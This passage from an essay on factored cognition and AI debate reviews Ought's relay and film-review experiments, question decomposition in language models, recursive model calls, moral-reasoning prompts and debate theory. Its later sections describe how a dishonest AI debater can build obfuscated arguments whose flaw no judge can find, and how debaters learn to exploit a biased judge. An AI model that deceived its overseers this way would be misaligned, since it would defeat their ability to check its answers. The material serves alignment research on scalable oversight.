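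He admitted that this resembles an older, failed approach to AI in which programmers tried to write down knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. He thought Ought's main advantage was that it could use extremely inefficient methods, since after distillation nobody would have to run the whole tree. For example, users who don't know a language might work out what a sentence means by considering every possible pair of phrases in it. But he expected finding the right way to split this task to be much harder than the task itself.

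Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a similar objection to Christiano's proposal in 2018. He doubted that a large group of people who each think for a short time could do everything one person can do after years of learning.

Another critic of the HCH tree tried to explain why thinking for a long time is so effective. People alternate between asking questions and answering them, and each answer helps them ask a better question next. Suppose each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* to what a person already understands. After *t* answers, her understanding has grown by a factor of

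(1 + *c*)^*t*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if a user has time for 20 sub-questions and each increases her understanding by 10%, she ends up with 1.1^20, or about 7 times, the understanding she started with. Someone who works on the problem for years might get through 10,000 questions. Even if each increases her understanding by only 0.1%, because she has to answer it herself and doesn't always succeed, she ends up with 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000 times, what she started with. Real progress comes in jumps, and nobody can measure understanding like this. Still, the calculation is a reason to think that excellent answers from helpers may not make up for how few questions each user can ask.

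The same critic pointed out that users lose information whenever they turn what they have learned into text. If the people in one branch of the tree work for 1,000 hours, the user above them reads only their reply and misses what she would have learned by doing the work herself. They also have to guess what she needs. A user who looks up glare may read that many patients get dry eyes, but leave it out because nobody asked about it.

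One reply is that users can ask how to approach a question, which helps when somebody already knows a good method. But the best next question often depends on what people have found out so far. Nobody would think of asking whether Dana's clinic has an old laser until they noticed that the clinic was cheap and that many of its patients got glare. To get useful advice on what to ask next, a user would have to describe everything people had found so far, and do so again after each new answer. The critic suspected that finding the right sub-questions might be most of the work, and that people can't split that work up very well.

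Supporters of amplification also reply that the trees can be much larger, and that software can reuse strategies that earlier users worked out, such as a good way of extracting definitions from a chapter and practising with them. On this view, nobody should expect a few dozen people without such help to solve the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook, and their failure wouldn't rule out the method. That seems fair, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because failure with human participants would prove very little, even though success would be encouraging.

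The objection is weaker if users only have to judge answers, since the experts can do the learning. A proof in linear algebra might contain the step *x*² + *x* + 1 = (*x* + ½)² + ¾. A judge who remembers school algebra can check this step without knowing what the proof is about, even though she could never have found the proof herself. Other steps will use concepts she lacks, and an expert would have to explain those. An expert can also explain the concepts in a moral argument, but can't give the judge experience she lacks.

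### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which volunteers solved programming puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, which was too short to learn much about the problem, and then handed over the notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle. Ought already had software for building question trees, but it let the relay players organise the work however they liked, to see how they would split it.

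The puzzles were like those on Project Euler, a website with mathematical problems for programmers. One puzzle on the site is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including the original. For comparison, the digits of 41,063,625, the cube of 345, can make three. A good programmer can expect to solve this puzzle in a few hours but won't get far in ten minutes.

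According to *Solving math problems by relay*, a later write-up of the experiment, the players solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A player who commented on the write-up remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. A few times, just reading took the player's full ten minutes. The work went much better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. In one puzzle about prime numbers, somebody had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

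Another reader suggested telling one in every few players to only tidy the notes. The player recalled that in at least one document, people had thought of this themselves and written it down for the others. More explanation doesn't always help, though. The discussion of *Solving math problems by relay* mentions a study in which each participant could tell the next only a little about how to use a tool. Those who tried to pass on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too soon.

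John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, later cited the relay as evidence that people are bad at solving problems by splitting them up. But one of the organisers said there wasn't much to conclude, since the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software might have caused the groups' difficulties. The relay was also harder than a question tree in one respect, because each player had to read notes that kept growing. In a tree, a user would see a short question and open only the pages she needed.

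The puzzles were also ones that one person can solve, so we would expect one person to do better. A commenter explained that researchers might accept the inefficiency because they can record thousands of examples of what people do in ten minutes and train a model on them, but can't collect many examples of what people do in ten years. The relay does seem to show that people work well on a small part if somebody else has understood enough of the whole to separate it out. With the prime numbers, separating out the part took one sentence. For "Should Dana have the surgery?", the person who separates out the parts also decides what matters.

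### Sub-questions for language models

The textbook problem affects language models differently because their training data includes many textbooks, and each copy of a model starts with everything the model learned in training. A copy that gets a sub-question about supersymmetry therefore doesn't have to learn physics from nothing in 15 minutes. The objection still applies to concepts that aren't in the training data, which matters if the aim is to do better than any existing expert.

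A more basic problem with early models was that they made too many mistakes. A post on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, describes a test in which GPT-3 calculated nested arithmetic expressions. At the lowest level of nesting, it got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. At the third level, these figures fell to 17% and under 2%. Splitting helped every time, but one wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will get all of 20 steps right about 36% of the time.

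*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compares three ways of having a model reason before it answers. The questions included whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the first method, ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model wrote out an argument and then an answer. In the second, it wrote sub-questions, such as how big a Great Dane is, and answered each in turn within the same text. In the third, which is closest to Ought's proposal, the model wrote the sub-questions first, and the researchers then gave it each one separately, without the original question or the answer choices. Finally, the model saw all the sub-answers together with the original question.

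The researchers wanted to know whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes down. A model can settle on an answer for some other reason and then write a plausible argument for it, so checking that argument reveals little. To test for this, they planted a mistake in the reasoning, had the model continue from there, and recorded how often its final answer changed. They also added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell.

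| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions, all in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions, answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

So answering the sub-questions separately lowered accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary reasoning. The model still did better than the 79.7% it got with worked examples but no reasoning. The benefit was that its answers depended more on what it had written. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model with separate sub-answers also needed more of it to reach its usual answer.

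It makes sense that the user's suggestion had less influence, because the copies that answered the sub-questions never saw it. It still had some influence, probably because the model saw it again at the last step. Suppose Dana writes that she is leaning towards surgery and asks what the model thinks. A copy asked only for the rate of glare doesn't know which answer she would like. But her remark may also be evidence of how much she dislikes her glasses, and in that case someone has to pass it on to the copy that needs it.

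A planted mistake changes the answer more often when the model relies on its stated reasoning, so more faithful reasoning also makes an error in a sub-answer more damaging. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them instead of fixing them. They tested one model, from the generation of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and could not directly see how it reached its answers. The four points and the gains could be quite different for a current model, especially one trained to split questions.

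### Models that call themselves

Since late 2025, researchers have found that separate calls can make models more accurate on long texts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model and let the model examine it by writing small programs. The model might search for a name, or cut the text into chapters and call itself on each one. Those calls can split their chapters further. The method is much like Ought's use of pointers to long documents.

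Zhang and colleagues report that the method works on inputs more than ten times as long as the model can take in at once. They tested it with GPT-5 on four kinds of long-input tasks. At a similar cost, the median improvement was 26% over a method that condenses the input to make it fit, and 13% over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to use the method. The trained model did 28% better than the original and came close to GPT-5 without the method on three of the tasks.

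*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) adds that on OOLONG, a test of finding and combining information from long inputs, the method still performed well at a million tokens, where models that read everything in one pass had become much worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the advantage to "context rot", models' loss of accuracy as their input grows, even when it still fits. Each call in a recursive system has a short input, so it avoids most of this loss. The guide also reports that Zhang's team got better results on difficult tests from GPT-5-mini with recursive calls than from the larger GPT-5 without them, and paid less per question.

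Some of this work isolates the parts completely. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can ask for help by writing a question between two special markers. The system then pauses the current text and starts a new call whose text contains only that question. The call writes its answer between another pair of markers, and the system adds the answer to the paused text and discards everything else the call wrote. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a stack of pages where the model sees only the top page. This is nearly the workspace that Ought designed for people in 2018. It also has a familiar weakness, which is that the model as defined gives no answer if the calls never finish.

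The reason for keeping the pieces apart has changed since 2018. Ought isolated its users so that nobody would build up an unrecorded understanding of the problem, though it knew this might make them less capable. With long inputs, isolation now makes the model more capable. The Anthropic result is consistent with this, because the quiz questions of 2023 were a line or two long and the model lost useful context when it couldn't see them. Separate calls seem to help when the full input is too long for the model to handle well, and to hurt when it is short. The tests have known answers, so they can't show whether a model would also weigh considerations better this way.

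For Dana, a recursive system could read 300 studies of eye surgery, one per call, and would probably find the rates of glare more reliably than if it read them all in a single pass. Once it has those rates, everything she needs to weigh fits on a page, so there is less reason to divide it up.

### Moral questions in fixed steps

Tests on moral questions have mostly used a list of steps that researchers wrote in advance. In 2022, Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced a prompt called MoralCoT, short for moral chain of thought, for cases in which people might accept breaking a rule, such as the rule against jumping a queue. Before giving a verdict, the model answered sub-questions, such as which rule the act would break, what that rule is for, and who would be better or worse off. With this prompt, a model predicted people's judgements better than the other models in the comparison.

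With a fixed list, nobody has to work out how to split the question, which is the hardest part of factored cognition. This works for queues because the same few things usually matter. The rule is there to be fair to people who are waiting, and most of them won't mind if someone only wants to ask where the toilets are. But the model's steps are set in advance, so if what matters is a promise somebody made last week, none of them will cover it.

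Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested a more general list of four steps: identify the key moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the matter from multiple perspectives, and combine all this into a judgement. They gave 100 scenarios to six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. On average, the models' verdicts agreed with 60.8% of the labels in existing datasets when the models followed the steps and 53.8% when they answered freely.

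The gain disappeared when the researchers also told the models to use a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics: accuracy was 53.4% with the steps and 54.0% without. These figures average over five theories, so one of them may have done better than the average suggests. The result also doesn't rule out a tree that assigns each theory to a different user, because somebody could then compare the one-sided answers, whereas in the experiment one theory had to produce the whole verdict.

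A step's wording may also push the model towards a particular theory. Huang and colleagues had another model estimate how much each of the five theories contributed to each step. For all three models they examined in detail, utilitarian reasoning was strongest at the third step, with about 28 points out of 100, even though the researchers had carefully avoided words like "consequences" and "duties". They suspect that the phrase "from multiple perspectives" leads the models to compare costs and benefits. The effect is modest, since an even split would give each theory 20 points. But anyone who writes sub-questions for a tree would have to watch for it, because a user or model that sees just one sub-question has only its wording to rely on.

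*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompt templates on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some were short and asked the question directly, gave the model a role, showed it five solved examples, or told it to make a brief plan and carry it out. Two were long and had several stages. In Self-Correct, the model revised its first answer, and in the other, it worked through thought experiments.

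The researchers used three tests of moral judgement. In the first, the models decided whether everyday acts were acceptable. In the second, Scruples, they read disputes posted on Reddit and said who was at fault. In the third, the researchers made small edits to scenarios and checked whether the models' verdicts changed when they should. For example, putting shampoo in someone's coffee is unacceptable, but putting sugar in it is fine.

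The long templates did much worse. Thomas and colleagues combined the three tests into a score from 0, for the worst results in the study, to 1, for the best.

| Template | Score on the three moral tests |
|---|---|
| Five examples with brief reasoning | 0.967 |
| Five examples | 0.948 |
| A role | 0.934 |
| Plan, then solve | 0.894 |
| Direct question | 0.847 |
| Reasoning from first principles | 0.845 |
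| Direct question with step-by-step reasoning | 0.827 |
| Reasoning from stated values | 0.686 |
| Self-Correct | 0.143 |
| Thought experiments | 0.136 |

A score of 0.136 means that the models were close to the bottom of the range in this study, not that they were right 14% of the time. On the everyday acts, the long templates often used more than 2,500 tokens per question, and up to about 13,000, but were less accurate than the short plan. With the short plan, GPT-4.1 used 642 tokens and got 96% right. Thomas and colleagues don't establish why the long templates failed. Perhaps a model that has to find fault with its own answer adds facts that aren't in the scenario, such as that the person with the coffee is diabetic. Self-Correct did get the sugar wrong in the example they give.

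Asking for step-by-step reasoning or reasoning from first principles also brought no overall gain over asking directly. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, gained seven points from their four steps. The two teams used different scenarios, models and prompts, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit of moral sub-steps depends heavily on how they are written.

Thomas and colleagues warn against reading too much into the ranking. They tested one generic version of each template, and a better design for self-correction might do well. The five examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, which probably helped the templates that included the examples. To save money, they ran the long templates on only 50 to 100 of the everyday acts, compared with 850 to 1,700 for the short ones, and ran each prompt once per question. The labels mostly reflect the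 views of English speakers in Western countries, and the Reddit users behind Scruples tend to be young and male.

These results are also limited as a test of factored cognition. The templates were single-pass, so the comparison doesn't test whether separate copies of a model can answer sub-questions well without seeing the whole question. The labels also record what people thought on reading a short scenario, so a model that split the question carefully and found a consideration most people had missed would lose a point. On Scruples, the best combination of model and template agreed with about 66% of the labels, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other 34% were the model's mistakes.

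### From "must" to "may"

A question tree also needs users who can combine normative sub-answers correctly. If one user finds that Dana must tell her employer about the glare, another should be able to conclude that she may tell him. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on simple inferences of this kind. The first column of results shows how often the models accepted that an obligatory act is permitted. The second shows how often they accepted the logically equivalent rule that an act that isn't permitted isn't obligatory. The last column shows how often they accepted a factual counterpart, that something certain is possible. Each figure comes from 60 problems.

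| Model | Obligatory, so permitted | Not permitted, so not obligatory | Certain, so possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 87% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 68% | 93% | 93% |

Every model was less reliable on the first inference than on its logical equivalent. GPT-4o also did better with sensible sentences (70%) than with sentences that contradict common sense (55%) or contain made-up words (45%), although the same rule applies to all of them. Giving it one solved example of each pattern raised its overall score to 82%. Telling the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score to 78% but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 18%.

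Some of the errors came from the wording of problems that expressed permission as "you can choose to". GPT-4o did not conclude that people who must look after their health can choose to do so, because it took "can choose to" to mean that this is optional. Plenty of people would agree with GPT-4o, so some of these errors may be faults in the test. Ozeki and colleagues also used other wordings, such as "you are allowed to", so "can choose to" may not explain all the errors. Newer models may have no trouble with these problems.

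The ambiguity would still matter in a tree. If a user asks whether Dana can choose to tell her employer, a copy that knows only that she must tell him might answer "no", meaning she has no choice. The user might think she isn't allowed to tell him. Someone who could see both workspaces would notice the misunderstanding at once.

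## Can a wrong answer pass because each step looks sound?

A checker who looks at the workspaces one at a time would miss the misunderstanding about Dana's employer, because each answer looks fine on its own. Ought's experiments with human judges are the most direct evidence on how often mistakes like this get through.

In the version Ought presented in 2019, the text might be an encyclopedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. One expert says the ship could have worked and another says it couldn't. The judge has never heard of the project. She asks for the best argument for the first answer, then asks how strong that argument is, and a new judge takes over. If the process fails, the cause could be a badly chosen question or a bad judgement. The experiment Ought published in January 2020 gave the judges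 a finished argument, so they no longer had to choose the questions.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure which it was. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and backed each with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

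Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. For comparison, Ought had people judge the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, or with neither.

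Ought prepared 51 arguments and analysed the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. The full arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and the analysis used 2,722 judgements.

To turn the judgements into a verdict, Ought took a chosen percentile of the estimates for each step. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if its percentile value was above a chosen threshold, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

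In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. The first two rows add up to 51 claims and the last to 49.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
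| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The first row is a reason to be careful with the other two. People who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. Their precision is still 100% because Ought picked the percentile and the threshold for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. With that much freedom, Ought could find a setting that by luck accepted two true claims and no false ones.

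Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate, so 69% is an improvement, but some of that improvement probably comes from the fitting. Ought also couldn't tell whether the subclaims made a real difference compared with quotations alone. The results for the full arguments were quite different under other settings.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
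| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates is close to the lowest, so the setting in the first row nearly gives every judge a veto. Each argument received about 32 judgements and passed only if hardly any judge found any step very implausible. This strict rule probably did best because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Their estimates for the same step also varied a lot.

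### Why judges accepted false claims

Ought counted nine false claims that the method accepted under the middle setting, although the precision in the table implies eight. In eight of the nine arguments, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight arguments had steps that were too complex, and seven had both faults.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The claim looked supported because its subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but nothing in them connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because a rebuttal had to be a quotation, and the review had no sentence saying that the connection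 was missing.

In other cases the quotations were misleading out of context. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college. A reader of the whole review would have noticed this from several passages, but it was hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

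The method also rejected 12 true claims. In half of these, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend a paragraph describing a film's scenes in a way that makes it sound good, without saying so in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, and using larger trees to make steps simpler. It also listed weaknesses in the experiment. Its own staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited arguments of this size. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, though Ought left out judgements from people who said this had influenced them.

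Missing evidence is a serious problem for advice too. Every step of an argument for Dana's surgery could be accurate and pass its check even if nobody mentioned her night shifts.

### The arithmetic of one weak step

Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better. Suppose a question has four sub-questions and each of those has four more, which makes 21 steps. If judges accept each sound step 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a completely sound tree survives with probability

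0.95^21 ≈ 0.34.

So the rule would reject about two in three sound arguments. Ought's judges were less reliable than this assumes. They accepted 10 of 24 true claims, with an average of 4.2 steps each, which corresponds to accepting about 81% of sound steps. At that rate, they would accept a sound 21-step tree about 1% of the time.

Longer trees let through fewer false claims, but only because the rule rejects more trees of every kind, sound or flawed. Suppose judges accept each sound step 95% of the time and a bad step 30% of the time. A 21-step tree with one bad step then passes with probability 0.30 × 0.95^20, or about 11%, while a four-step tree with the same flaw passes about 26% of the time. Without the flaw, the 21-step tree passes about 34% of the time and the four-step tree 81%. At either length, a sound tree is about three times as likely to pass as a flawed one.

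More judges per step would help with careless mistakes. If five people vote on each step and each accepts a sound step 95% of the time, all the steps in a sound 21-step tree pass about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help with a fault that most people miss. If 70% of judges fail to notice that evidence is missing, a majority of five will accept the step 84% of the time.

The rule can also be too lenient. Suppose an argument has four steps, and judges consider each one 80% likely to be right. If the threshold for passing is 50%, all four steps pass. But if errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all four are right is only 0.8^4, or about 41%. The argument probably contains a mistake even though no step looks weak. Its conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

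This applies only to arguments that need every step, and advice often rests on several separate reasons. If Dana has three reasons to keep her glasses and one turns out to be mistaken, she still has two good ones, so a rule that throws out the whole argument would be wrong.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In debate, an opponent has an incentive to look for the weak step, so judges don't have to check every step. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested this with people arguing about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they had fixed several problems with the rules of debate but had not solved a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither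 can find the mistake.

Suppose Dana's clinic has treated 1,024 patients, and an expert claims that none of them has lasting glare. His opponent knows that the clinic's insurer has paid for exactly one case, but not whose it was. The expert splits his claim into one about the first 512 patients and one about the other 512. One of these must be false, but the opponent has to guess which. He then splits whichever half she attacks, and they repeat this until one patient is left after ten rounds. The judge telephones that patient. There is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that the patient is fine, in which case the judge wrongly concludes that the expert was right.

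Here the opponent could show the judge the insurer's letter. But a dishonest debater can also respond to any long honest argument by insisting that it contains a mistake he can't locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. The honest debater says it has smaller factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has no such factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can't say which half is false without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says he can't find the error in the proof either, but that there must be one. Almost every step the judge could check on either side would look correct.

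Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through this example because the two arguments look so different. They found no such difference in the physics debates, and they could construct misleading arguments of this kind for every question they had studied. The debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both points in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has built up so many false assumptions that a false answer is easy to defend.

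Honest arguments didn't look much simpler. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that had around 30 parts with less than half the tree unpacked. At the ends of the branches, the two sides might differ only over whether something was almost certain or 96% likely, so the judge often had to be 99% sure of a point to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask.

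They concluded that judges can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong. They thought many important decisions have no such argument. For example, a surgeon's long experience may justify confidence about which patients will be unhappy, even if the surgeon can't lay out steps that a layperson could check. Barnes added in a comment that amplification has the same weakness. A tree may contain sub-questions that the model can't answer, and people may not be able to tell it from a good tree without unpacking all of it.

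A moral argument can also have this structure. Suppose that one minute of night driving is acceptable for Dana, and that one more minute never turns an acceptable shift into an unacceptable one. It follows, after 479 steps, that an eight-hour shift is acceptable. Judges who each saw one step would probably accept it. In the clinic example, the insurer's letter proves that there is a flaw. Here, people who like the conclusion may deny that any step is false, and their critics can't point to one that is.

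### What the theory promises

The original 2018 debate proposal included an encouraging result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. A judge who can do only a manageable amount of work can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by following one debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains the problems a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. As in the holiday debate, the judge follows one well-chosen path instead of checking the whole tree of possible arguments.

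But perfect players need unlimited computing power. With it, the opponent would know which patient has glare. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters' computing power is limited, judges can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA, which are roughly those for which a debater could write out a complete proof of manageable length. A 2024 scheme lets an honest debater with limited computing power win every time, but only by writing out the full argument, which gives up most of the advantage of following a single path.

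Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep that advantage by changing the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim further. After the last split, a person judges what is left. If Bob was off in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses the same amount, which is larger the further off he was.

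Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and a person then checks it. Nine times in ten, the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten, it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know something about which subclaim is false.

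Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can find probabilities that she can't exploit by more than a small amount, and he doesn't need vastly more computation than she does to find them. This holds even when her argument is deliberately obscure. They also prove that an honest Alice can win under two assumptions.

The first is that Alice can correctly answer every sub-question in her own argument. The second, called stability, is that small doubts about the sub-answers add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

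Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. With 60 studies, 40 would be in favour, and ten of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study means at most a 4% doubt about the majority. For a chain of 21 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 21. This method therefore does worst on long chains of necessary steps, which are the kind of argument that Ought's rule suits.

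If all of Alice's arguments for a true answer are unstable, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge cannot tell such an argument from a dishonest one. The method therefore rejects some right answers along with the obscure wrong ones.

The guarantees weaken quickly as trees grow. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/4^4, or about 0.004, while she can gain or lose as much as 1 in a single round. If the developers want her to be right at least 95% of the time, the theorem requires each assumption to hold for all but about 1 question in 25,600. Bob's work also grows by a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about nine billion billion for 21. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the definition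 of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

Dana's question about surgery could easily be stable, because if the recommendation depends only on whether the weight on lasting glare is above 3, it is exactly as doubtful as the answer to that question. The first assumption is the obstacle, because it requires "Is the weight above 3?" to have a correct answer that Alice knows and a person can confirm.

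### Learning what the judge will accept

These theorems describe debaters who have already found good strategies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that this leaves out how the debaters are trained. They also doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly in raw computation. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in these theorems, so an AI system that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that come up in practice.

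In this model, a Proposer answers a long series of questions and a Responder argues against each answer. They don't know the judge's standards in advance and never see the right answers, so their only feedback is the judge's verdicts. An AI model trained to give moral advice is in a similar position, since the judge's standards are much of what it has to learn.

How the Responder is scored greatly affects whether wrong answers pass. If its goal is only to limit its losses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because the Responder may face a Proposer who is always right. It can then respond so badly that wrong answers get through. In one small example, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the Proposer starts with a wrong answer, the Responder's reply leads the judge to accept it, and the Proposer keeps giving it forever. If the Responder is instead scored only on the losses it could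 have avoided, the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

In another example, debaters who compete under this better scoring can still leave wrong answers in half of the rounds, while two who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look into training debaters to cooperate. They constructed these cases to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from them how often it does. However, the Google DeepMind models that Kenton and colleagues trained did become more accurate at mathematics by arguing against each other.

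Their result about unreliable judges is more worrying for moral questions. In one case they describe, if the judge always applies her standard correctly, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the series. If she misjudges 100 rounds, they should expect to make at least 150 mistakes. In harder cases, each misjudged round can lead to many more. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers with a few errors mixed in, the share of mistakes eventually falls to about the share of errors.

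### Judges with biases

Lechner and colleagues let the misjudged rounds fall anywhere. A biased judge repeats the same kind of mistake, and debaters trained to win will find out what it is. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is willing to correct a bias when someone points it out may reach a fairer verdict than she would alone, but if she welcomes anything that supports her bias, she will reward debaters for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell conjecture that debate works only for judges above some level of ability.

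They say this is only an intuition. The level of skill a judge needs might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them, or debate might help somewhat across a wide range of skill. They also don't know whether people are above or below that level. They would like to find "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who for years predicted world events better than many professionals.

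Researchers need questions with known answers to identify good judges. For moral questions, they would have to choose people who did well on factual questions and hope that the ability carries over. But someone who judges physics arguments well may follow every step of an argument about night driving and still give no weight to cyclists' interests.

In informal trials, Irving and Askell showed how a judge can go wrong without being biased. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so believed the expert who was lying. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. Judges in a question tree could also ask questions, but a misunderstanding that begins in one workspace may cause problems only in another.

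### Debates on questions with no agreed answer

Most tests of debate have used questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier tests in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. In 2022, Parrish and others found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and others found that debate helped when only the debaters could read the text, and that it worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Khan and others reported that debates between stronger language models made weaker judges more accurate, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In 2025, Rahman and others tested debate on disputed claims about Covid-19 and the climate, using judges with opposing views, and concluded that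 it helps people assess such claims.

Carro and colleagues instead used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They began with 300 questions and asked each one five times to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took a model's most frequent answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145. In each debate, two models had three turns of about 200 words, and the only judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked the winner.

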